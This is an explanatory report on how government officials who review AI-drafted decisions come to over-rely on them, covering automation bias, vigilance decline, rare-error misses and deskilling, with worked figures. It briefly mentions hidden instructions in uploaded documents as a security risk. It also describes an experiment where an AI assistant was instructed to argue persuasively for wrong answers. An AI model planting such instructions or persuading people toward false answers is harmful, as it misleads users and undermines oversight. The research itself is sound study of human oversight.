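# Monitoring over-reliance and loss of vigilance among officials who use government AI systems

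## What the proposals ask agencies to measure

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions about individuals, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit or whether a claim looks fraudulent. In many agencies, an official reads the AI output before it takes effect and can change or reject it. Lawmakers and agencies call this human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop", and it works as a safeguard only if the official notices when the system is wrong. Agencies often test the software but seldom test whether the official still catches its errors after months of use. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have argued that agencies should test this too.

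In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads the application form, payslips and tenancy agreement for each housing support claim and drafts a decision with reasons. An official, the *reviewer*, opens the draft next to the file and approves it, edits it or sends it back. After six months in which the drafts have nearly always been right, one treats a single back payment as monthly income and refuses the claim. The reviewer will see the mistake if she opens the payslip in the file, and the claimant's help with rent depends on her doing so.

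### Terms and time scales

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines *over-reliance* as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. The reviewer is over-reliant in this sense if she approves the refusal although she would have got the income right by herself. Many earlier measures counted how often people accepted wrong suggestions. That count is too crude under the newer definition, because it includes cases where a reviewer accepts a legal error that she would also have made unaided because she doesn't know the rule. An agency that wants to measure over-reliance therefore needs to estimate how well its reviewers perform without the AI. The opposite failing, *under-reliance*, is rejecting AI advice that is better than the person's own answer.

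Psychologists have two main accounts of how people come to over-rely on automation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, where a reviewer follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Complacency* is reduced checking of a system because it has usually been right. A complacent reviewer, for example, does not open the payslip. Researchers had long studied the two separately, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of that research, treats them as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. Complacency appears in both experts and novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals,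 and training or instructions do not prevent it. These findings are a problem for agencies because the cheapest responses to a missed error are to remind staff to check and to require a second signature.

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep noticing rare, unannounced errors. *Deskilling* is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, through lack of practice.

These processes run at different speeds. Within a single shift, the reviewer tires and becomes less likely to spot a rare error; in demanding conditions, this decline can begin within minutes. Over weeks, she learns that the drafts are usually right and checks them less, and a night's sleep does not reverse that. Over months or years, she may lose the skill to check them, because she no longer calculates anyone's income from raw documents. The closest measurement of this loss comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity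 under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After hospitals introduced AI-assisted detection, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients could account for part of the fall.

A case file doesn't show whether a reviewer missed a wrong draft because they were tired, trusted the system or were out of practice, so agencies need different comparisons to separate these causes. For fatigue, an agency can compare how well reviewers catch errors early and late in a shift. For growing trust, it can compare the same reviewers at different points after the system's introduction. For skill loss, it needs to test reviewers with the AI switched off. As Gan and Gan observe, a person may perform better with a tool while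 learning less from the work, and a test taken with the tool cannot reveal this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps by themselves, but they draw largely on evidence from older kinds of automation.

### Spatola's proposal for the public sector

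In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (May 2026), the social psychologist Spatola applied this worry to government. Several US states, including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, were then building rules for public-sector AI that included human review. Spatola welcomed the rules but thought them incomplete. He argued that policy discussion focuses on whether the agency disclosed the system, whether anyone carried out an assessment, and whether a person can technically intervene before the final decision. The benefits office could meet all three conditions and still employ a reviewer who approves whatever appears on her screen.

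He asks agencies to test whether users can detect model failures *after repeated exposure*. Reviewers tested during training week are alert, curious about the new tool and not yet used to its being right, so a test at six months better measures the safeguard that claimants depend on. He also wants rules to require monitoring of over-reliance after deployment. He objects to judging systems by speed and productivity alone while ignoring "long-term degradation in vigilance and responsibility". The number of cases closed per day can rise while reviewers get worse at catching the system's mistakes, and a dashboard that tracks only closed cases will not show that decline.

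The rest of the proposal concerns job design. Agencies should check that reviewers have enough time to scrutinise a draft, train them in how people make decisions as well as in how to use the tool, and make sure they can use their right to override in practice. Spatola argues that where an office sets productivity targets and managers endorse the system, relying on it is a reasonable choice for the individual rather than a personal failing, because questioning a draft is more trouble than it seems to be worth.

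The proposal is a short opinion article with little detail on measurement. It gives no test procedure, no interval between tests and no detection rate below which an agency must act. Part of its support comes from *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), an experiment on formats of chatbot assistance, a setting quite different from benefits casework. "Responsibility" is also harder to measure than vigilance, because an office can count missed errors, but it is much less clear what it would count to show that a reviewer no longer feels answerable for a decision.

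Other authors describe some of the missing procedures. Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills, which use deliberate mistakes to find over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues would also check work records for signs of it, such as review times that shrink while approval rates stay constant. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to evaluate performance. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), which covers fraud detection in US federal agencies, argues that pilots and audits should examine how staff use AI outputs as well as whether the model is accurate.

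### Why model accuracy is not enough

The case for measuring the reviewer rests on a small piece of arithmetic. A wrong decision leaves the benefits office only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers catch, so the share they miss is one minus that rate, and

Undetected-error rate = AI error rate × (1 − detection rate).

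Suppose the office replaces its model with a more accurate one, and its reviewers check less carefully because they see fewer mistakes. The figures below are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong drafts | 500 | 200 |
| Share of wrong drafts missed | 20% | 70% |
| Undetected errors | 100 | 140 |
| Undetected-error rate | 1.0% | 1.4% |

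The newer model makes 60 percent fewer errors, but 40 percent more errors reach claimants. Because the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, the office is worse off if the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by more than 2.5 times, from 20 percent to above 50 percent. If the share grows by less, the upgrade still helps, even though the reviewers have become less careful.

The formula shows only that accuracy figures leave open whether better models make reviewers this much worse. Harvard D3, a Harvard research institute, similarly warns business leaders that combined human-AI performance may not rise in step with AI accuracy. Gan and Gan model a related problem, in which people check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. While the checker is working, an organisation with the weakest checker catches 86.8 percent of errors, and one with the strongest catches 99.3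 percent. But the organisation with the strongest checker stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its people catch only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for people used to the weakest checker. In these simulations, the better checker leaves people less able to catch errors on their own but still reduces the total missed over a long run that includes the failures, to 8.8 percent from 15.0 percent with the weakest checker.

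The formula leaves out false alarms and the severity of errors. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct AI outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. An agency has to record it alongside the detection rate, because a reviewer who sends back every draft has a detection rate of 100 percent without telling good drafts from bad ones. Severity is missing because the table counts a misspelt street name and a wrongful refusal as one error each. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* argues more generally that average performance can hide rare but severe failures.

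The AI error rate is the easier of the formula's two factors to estimate, because an agency can have experts check a sample of outputs. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a similar check by the British Home Office, in which 45 of 203 AI-written summaries of asylum interviews failed. The officials who decide the claims read these summaries. Such a check doesn't measure the other factor, the detection rate. Estimating that requires knowing which outputs were wrong and finding out what the reviewers did with them.

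The *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, is no substitute, although most case-management systems could produce it in an afternoon. In the invented office, assuming no false alarms, reviewers overrode 400 of 10,000 drafts under the older model and 60 under the newer one, a fall from 4 percent to 0.6 percent. A manager would probably conclude that the new model is better. That is correct, but reviewers were also catching a smaller share of its errors. Had they still caught 80 percent, the override rate would have fallen only to 1.6 percent. Without a separate estimate of the AI error rate, the manager can't tell from the override rate whether reviewers are still catching the same share of errors.

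### How NIST defines post-deployment monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues, is the fullest official account of what measurement after deployment might include. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for technical standards, published it in March 2026. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. These definitions cover a single test of reviewers six months after launch, or a study in one pilot office. Monitoring in this sense is limited to the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes wider social and economic indicators. *Position*, an earlier paper by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, urged governments to go further and connect data on how people use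 AI with data on incidents and effects across society.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies each of them to the benefits office.

| Category | What it measures | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Share of drafts with a wrong income figure |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Hours in which the drafting tool is down |
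| Human factors | Interactions between people and the system | Whether reviewers open the payslip before approving |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Hidden instructions in an uploaded document |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether refusal letters state the required reasons |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Changes in who gives up on a claim |

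A reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong drafts the reviewer catches, belongs under NIST's human factors category, but the fit is imperfect. The category's guiding question is whether the system is transparent to humans and of high quality, which focuses on the software. An agency could answer it with a user survey without measuring how many wrong drafts its staff approve.

The six categories came from workshops and a literature review, not from new measurements of deployed systems. The team began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories. In April and May 2025 it held three virtual workshops: one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants from a NIST consortium. It then expanded the literature review to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.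 The publication records what practitioners think is missing and does not set a standard for agencies to meet.

Practitioners thought a good deal was missing under human factors. The subject took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. They list five gaps:

- too little research on feedback loops between people and AI systems;
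- limited understanding of what users intend and perceive;
- limited understanding of how users interact with a system and behave around it;
- little knowledge of who the users are;
- poor use of the activity data that systems already collect.

They add that the burden of gathering feedback is a practical barrier, since users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. *New Report*, NIST's short summary of the publication, lists research on feedback loops first among the gaps it highlights.

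The third gap is the most relevant to the benefits office. A workshop participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning "how users change behavior based on using these systems". Engineers already monitor models for drift, which is a change in a model's inputs or performance after release. But a reviewer's behavior may change while the model stays the same, and testing the model alone would not detect that. Two obstacles that the publication lists under functionality also apply to monitoring the reviewer. Agencies often lack verified correct answers to compare outputs with, and long-term tracking requires money and staff time.

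*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an October study of repeated work with AI agents, describes changes in the quality of oversight during ongoing use as still poorly understood, particularly when people keep reviewing and approving work without any signal that they should look more closely.

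## How repeated exposure lowers error detection

Psychologists have studied why people stop noticing things since the 1940s. Their work suggests two more reasons, besides fatigue, growing trust and loss of skill, why the reviewer in the benefits office could start to miss errors. She sees so few wrong drafts that she may stop expecting them, and she is given each answer instead of working it out herself. Nearly all the experiments behind these explanations lasted a few hours at most. The main exceptions are studies of colonoscopy, which compared doctors' work over months, and their results conflict.

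### Attention during long watches

In 1943 the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators missed German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He built a laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. They began to miss more double steps after 10 to 15 minutes, and detection kept falling until about the half-hour mark (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015, *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*). Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

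*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports, from a review of some 75 years of research, that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that keeping watch is hard mental work that people find stressful, so the decline should not be put down to laziness in an easy job.

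A fall in detections can mean two different things, and researchers separate them with signal detection theory. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a person can tell a wrong draft from a right one. The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence she needs before she calls a draft wrong. Both come from the detection rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

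The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of wrong drafts and wrongly rejects 10 percent of right ones has a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 0. Some months later, she catches only 70 percent of wrong drafts. If her false alarm rate has dropped to about 2 percent, d′ is still 2.6 and c has risen to about 0.8, so she can tell the drafts apart as well as before but has become reluctant to object. If her false alarm rate is still 10 percent, d′ has fallen to 1.8 and c has risen only to 0.4, so she has mostly become worse at telling the drafts apart.

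Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people on a long watch become more reluctant to report a signal (a criterion shift) or less able to distinguish signals from other items (a loss of sensitivity). Broadbent and Gregory found a more cautious criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. Some early investigators thought that criterion shifts dominate when items arrive slowly and that losses of sensitivity grow as items arrive faster. Klein and Feltmate also take seriously the possibility that people look away or think about something else. During such a lapse a person reports nothing, and in the statistics this looks much like a mixture of a criterion shift and a loss of sensitivity.

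Much of this may not carry over to casework. In the 42 vigilance studies of one meta-analysis that Speed and colleagues cite, no target stayed visible for longer than a second and a half, so a brief lapse meant a miss. A payslip, by contrast, stays in the file until the reviewer opens it. Results for self-paced inspection are mixed. Airborne inspectors looking for noxious weeds got worse over several hours, but inspectors testing for flaws with electrical currents showed no decline over four hours. Inspectors in the field also tend to search for only 5 to 15 minutes before another duty interrupts them, and a caseworker's day is probably similar. Fatigue within a shift may well be the least important cause for caseworkers, even though it is the best documented.

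### Rare errors

Even a rested reviewer with all the time she needs can miss errors when almost every draft is right. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2005 with a paper on visual search, the task of finding a target among other items. People who rarely come across a target often fail to notice it when it does appear, which is called the *prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the share that people miss from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent.

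A meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications compared searches in which about half the trials contained a target with searches in which targets were rare, most often between 2 and 5 percent of trials. When targets were rare, people shifted their criterion by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Expertise gave no reliable protection, as radiologists and security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. On one leading account, rarity also affects how long people look before giving up. If the same effects occur in a benefits office, a reviewer who rarely sees errors in AI drafts would need a more glaring contradiction before objecting to one, and would approve it after a shorter look.

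An overall error rate can hide how rare each kind of error is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players spotted only 27 percent of those. A drafting system that is wrong in 2 percent of cases makes many different mistakes, and a reviewer might see a back payment treated as monthly income only once in several thousand files. If the game results apply to reviewers, she could catch most of the system's common errors and still miss that one.

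Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, observed that people respond more quickly when targets are rare, and found that such misses are easy to reduce when people can correct their responses. If haste is the cause, a reviewer who approves a wrong draft might recognise the mistake a moment later and correct it, provided the software lets her withdraw the approval. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses to drifting attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 percent of trials.

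The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the pooled data, smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria, because the original papers reported too little information. The comparisons also involve a drop in prevalence of at least 25 percentage points. If an agency replaces a model that errs 5 percent of the time with one that errs 2 percent of the time, the error rate drops by only three points, and errors were already rare. The experiments are good evidence that reviewers will miss many rare errors, but weaker evidence that such an upgrade will make them miss a much larger share.

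In the pooled data, people shifted further towards answering "nothing there" when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback the shift was smaller, and in some classification tasks it reversed, as people widened the category to include items they would earlier have passed. Caseworkers seldom hear whether an approval was correct, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate what happens to them. Some reviewers might even start sending back sound drafts.

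### Steady automation

Unlike a participant in a search experiment, a reviewer of AI drafts checks a task that a system has already done, usually well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the classic test of how this affects checking. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

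After about 20 minutes, people using automation whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at spotting its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. The constant group included people with low-reliability automation as well as people with high-reliability automation, so consistency appears to have mattered more than the level of reliability. A second experiment removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving participants only to watch for malfunctions. They then caught failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. This fits the 2010 review's finding that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. A reviewer who also answers the phone and chases missing documents works in conditions closer to those of the first experiment.

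The simulation lasted two hours in total, and its automation was a warning routine that did not write out reasons. It therefore shows how quickly complacency can begin, but not how far it goes after six months. It is also unclear what counts as steady reliability in an office. A drafting system may be reliable on simple claims but poor on claims from self-employed applicants, and the reviewer may see only its average reliability.

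Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard found that an AI's quality can also affect how carefully people check its work. In his field experiment, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. He randomly gave them an AI that was about 99, 85 or 75 percent accurate, or no AI, and told them which quality they had. Recruiters with the 75 percent system outperformed those with the 85 percent system, spent more time on each application and checked the AI's claims. Those with better AI worked faster and delegated more.

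The weaker system was wrong 25 percent of the time and the better one 15 percent. If uncaught AI errors were the only source of bad decisions, recruiters with the better system must have missed a share of its errors more than 1.67 times (25 divided by 15) as large as the share missed by recruiters with the weaker system. But careless checking can't raise the rate of uncaught errors above the system's own error rate. A recruiter who accepts everything from a 99 percent accurate system is wrong about 1 percent of the time.

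Dell'Acqua's paper dates from 2022, so the accuracy of its two weaker systems is a poor guide to that of current ones. The study is still useful because he told the recruiters in advance how good their system was. Those with the better system had heard that it was usually right before they opened the first résumé, so they didn't need weeks of use to learn this. If an agency announces a new tool's accuracy when introducing it, reviewers might check less from the first day. This doesn't settle whether the time saved sometimes justifies checking less.

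### Ready answers

The form of the help also affects how much thinking a person does before accepting it. In his 2024 experiment on chatbot assistance, Spatola compared instructions alone, answers alone, and the two combined. Someone given only instructions must still solve the problem, and so has a chance to notice an error, while someone given an answer only has to accept or reject it. The draft decisions in the benefits office are closest to the combined format, because they give both a result and the reasoning for it.

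An AI system's reasoning can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it gives the reviewer something to check. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 420 students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The students first answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. They then received advice on five of the questions from an AI assistant. The fifth was always one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. When it only named that answer in a one-line message, 17 percent of students switched to it. When it could discuss the question with them, 42 percent did. Those who switched did so within five minutes. The researchers had instructed the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, which no agency would do,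 so the gap is probably smaller for an ordinary drafting tool.

Knowing how AI works does not reliably protect people from being misled by its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

Ready answers may also prevent people from learning. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 adults puzzles in which they used clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for the first 8 minutes and the last 8. In the 20 minutes between, two of the three groups could use AI help. The AI gave the correct position of either one object or three, and participants lost a few points for using it.

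In the last phase, people who had asked for help on more than 40 percent of the puzzles took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly. People who had started at the same level and never used AI took 78 seconds and placed 5.0. Lighter users did about as well as their own matched non-users. The quality of the help also mattered. Participants who could see three positions did better while they had the AI and, on average, no worse afterwards. Those who could see only one did no better while they had it and seemed to do slightly worse later, although that difference could be due to chance.

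Participants chose how often to ask the AI. Wu and colleagues matched heavy users with non-users on starting performance, but the heavy users may also have been less interested in the puzzles or more tired, and either would slow them down at the end. The experiment lasted about an hour, and it tested learning rather than error detection because the AI was always right. For an agency, it mainly raises a question about new staff, who may review AI drafts before they have learned to assess a claim themselves.

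### Unpractised skill

Experienced staff already have the skill, but it may fade with time. An experimental session is too short to show this, and the most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* found the six-point fall in adenoma detection. It covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures done without AI.

This study is a better guide to working life than any puzzle because the doctors were practising professionals and the outcome matters to patients. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in patients, effort or workload. Sánchez classes the result as a signal, his term for a finding from a single study or from a design that cannot rule out such causes, and not as a demonstrated effect.

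A trial in Norway later tested the same idea and found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

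| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed reliably from its rate before the AI, once the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. For all 13 doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.95 times the odds before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.11. By a rough calculation, the fall in the Lancet study corresponds to a ratio of 0.73, which is below the Norwegian study's interval.

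The two results may still be compatible, because the studies measured different things. The Norwegian doctors' score excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, while the Lancet study counted adenomas. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from finding small adenomas. Doctors found adenomas of 5 millimetres or less in 33.7 percent of patients with AI and 26.5 percent without it. If doctors come to depend on AI especially for small growths, the Norwegian measure would miss part of the loss of skill. The Norwegian doctors also had fairly little exposure to AI, at about 180 AI-assisted procedures for each experienced doctor and 93 for each inexperienced one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some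 loss of skill.

Some evidence suggests that early training with AI helps doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors' independent work and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Differences in talent among so few doctors could easily explain this result.

Few long studies exist outside medicine. The news digest AInauten describes an MIT study in which people used a chatbot to help them recognise false news. By the fourth week they were 15.3 percent worse at judging new items without it, yet about a quarter of them believed they had improved. This account is second-hand, and better evidence is needed. If the pattern holds, however, an agency cannot rely on reviewers' own assessments of whether they have kept their skills.

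Casework may differ from all of these. Spotting a polyp depends on perception under time pressure, whereas assessing a claim means applying rules to documents, and a reviewer can look up the rules. But the rules also change, and a reviewer who no longer calculates claimants' incomes may never properly learn the new ones.

### People who adjust their reliance

The experiments by Jones and colleagues are the best recent evidence that repeated exposure does not always lead people to trust an assistant regardless of its record. In each experiment, participants had four conversations in which the assistant built up a good or bad record, then a fifth in which it disagreed with them. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation and others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

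| Participant's own answer | Feedback | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from the 420-student experiment, in which the researchers assigned feedback at random, and they exclude students who saw only one-line messages. People relied far less on an assistant that had been wrong if they got feedback, but a record of four errors made no reliable difference if they didn't. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online and a newer model, people who got feedback also responded to the assistant's record. After four correct answers, 90 percent switched, compared with 55 percent when only two of the four had been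 correct.

People can adjust quickly if someone tells them when the assistant is wrong, which is evidence against the idea that error detection inevitably declines. Reviewers might stay more alert in an office where they learn the outcome of their decisions than in one where they hear nothing more about the drafts they approve.

Feedback made things worse in the third row of the table, where the assistant had been right four times and then argued for a wrong answer against people who knew the right one. This is roughly the position of a reviewer whose system is nearly always correct. Of those who had received feedback, 67 percent gave in, compared with 38 percent of those who had received none. Feedback had confirmed that the assistant deserved trust, so people were more likely to accept its one wrong answer. The same thing happens in visual search, where people who get constant feedback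 learn that targets are rare and become slower to report one.

Both results follow if people use feedback to estimate how often the system fails. Frequent failures give them a reason to check its output, but a 2 percent failure rate gives them little reason to open the payslip, even if they estimate that rate correctly. A reviewer can therefore know the system's average accuracy and still miss most of its errors. Telling reviewers that the system is 98 percent accurate may do more harm than good unless they also learn what its errors look like.

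People's beliefs about an assistant poorly predict how they use it. Students who had received feedback on an assistant that was always wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent still sided with it on a question they were unsure about, compared with the roughly 40 percent expected from chance switching.

All of this took place in a single session with five short conversations. Nobody had money or a claimant's rent at stake, and the assistants were either far worse than a system an agency would buy or gave people only four answers by which to judge them. Months of use could produce stronger habits, or the novelty could wear off and people could become more critical.

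Trust in the assistant was also high from the beginning of the experiments, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as the assistant proved itself. In the fourth experiment, 83 percent of the people whom the AI contradicted in their first conversation switched to its answer. A good record raised that figure only to 90 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. If reviewers behave the same way, some of what looks like decline after six months will have been present in the first week. An agency can distinguish early over-reliance from later decline only if it also tested its reviewers at the start.

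## What studies and incidents show about public officials

Most of the experiments described so far tested students, online volunteers or doctors. Fewer studies have tested civil servants, police officers, judges and caseworkers, and those studies don't show officials approving whatever a system produces. In several, officials followed advice that agreed with what they already thought and resisted advice that didn't. This selectiveness protects a claimant if the official's own view is sound, but not if the official and the system are wrong in the same direction.

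### Advice that fits a prior view

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran a series of experiments in the Netherlands on how people use algorithmic advice in public-sector decisions. In the first, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often, as would be expected if people defer to machines in particular. The second experiment had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype *selective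 adherence*.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then tested Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to such bias. This is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal for comparison. If they are right, civil servants might become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

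The null result on automation bias is also narrow, because the experiments tested only whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Someone who accepts advice from both without checking it would show no bias on this measure, but would still approve the wrong refusal in the benefits office.

Dutch police officers took part in a similar test, using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, which uses data to forecast crime. According to *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), they trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgment, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on trust. This suggests that officers can correct some faulty advice, because they hesitate when a recommendation clashes with their judgment. For the same reason, a fair system is unlikely to correct an officer's own bias. The safeguard also works only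 if officers have a view of the case before they accept the advice. A benefits reviewer who reads the AI's draft before the file, or never reads the file, may not form one.

Older evidence on the police is less encouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of such policies, cites research in which police followed incorrect algorithmic advice even though they were supposed to oversee the algorithm and did not have to obey it. The two findings are compatible if the wrong advice happened to match the officers' own hunches, but they may also differ because the systems and tasks were different.

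American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but typically in harmful ways, according to the same review. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two examples. In Kentucky, judges who received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. In Maryland, where human error had made some sentencing recommendations wrong, judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences. An agency that tracked only how often judges overrode the advice might mistake these harmful decisions for good oversight.

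The type of task may explain part of the difference between groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle find the correct answer. Research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, has mostly used forecasts of human behavior, where every predictor makes mistakes and people lose patience with a machine after seeing it err. Judging a defendant's risk, a teacher's future performance or the likelihood of a crime is forecasting, while checking an income figure against a payslip is closer to diagnosis. Studies of officials may therefore understate how readily a benefits reviewer would accept a wrong draft.

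### The child-welfare scoring fault

The most informative study of officials at work came about by accident. Workers at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to *screen in* a call (send it for investigation) or screen it out. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to predict whether the children will later enter care outside the home or become the subject of another call. The tool displays a single score from 1 to 20. If the score for out-of-home placement is 18 or more, it also labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

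The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Its live database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, and information about the adults in a case could also change after the tool had run. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most scores were right or nearly right, but the errors created a natural experiment in which workers unknowingly received some wrong scores. Researchers could not ethically have assigned wrong scores to real families at random.

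The researchers had data on 11,802 calls, after excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. The table shows how often workers screened in cases that looked alike on their computers.

| Score on the worker's screen | Cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | All others | About 30% |
| Mandatory screen-in | All | 66% |
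| Mandatory screen-in | Label was wrong | 57% |

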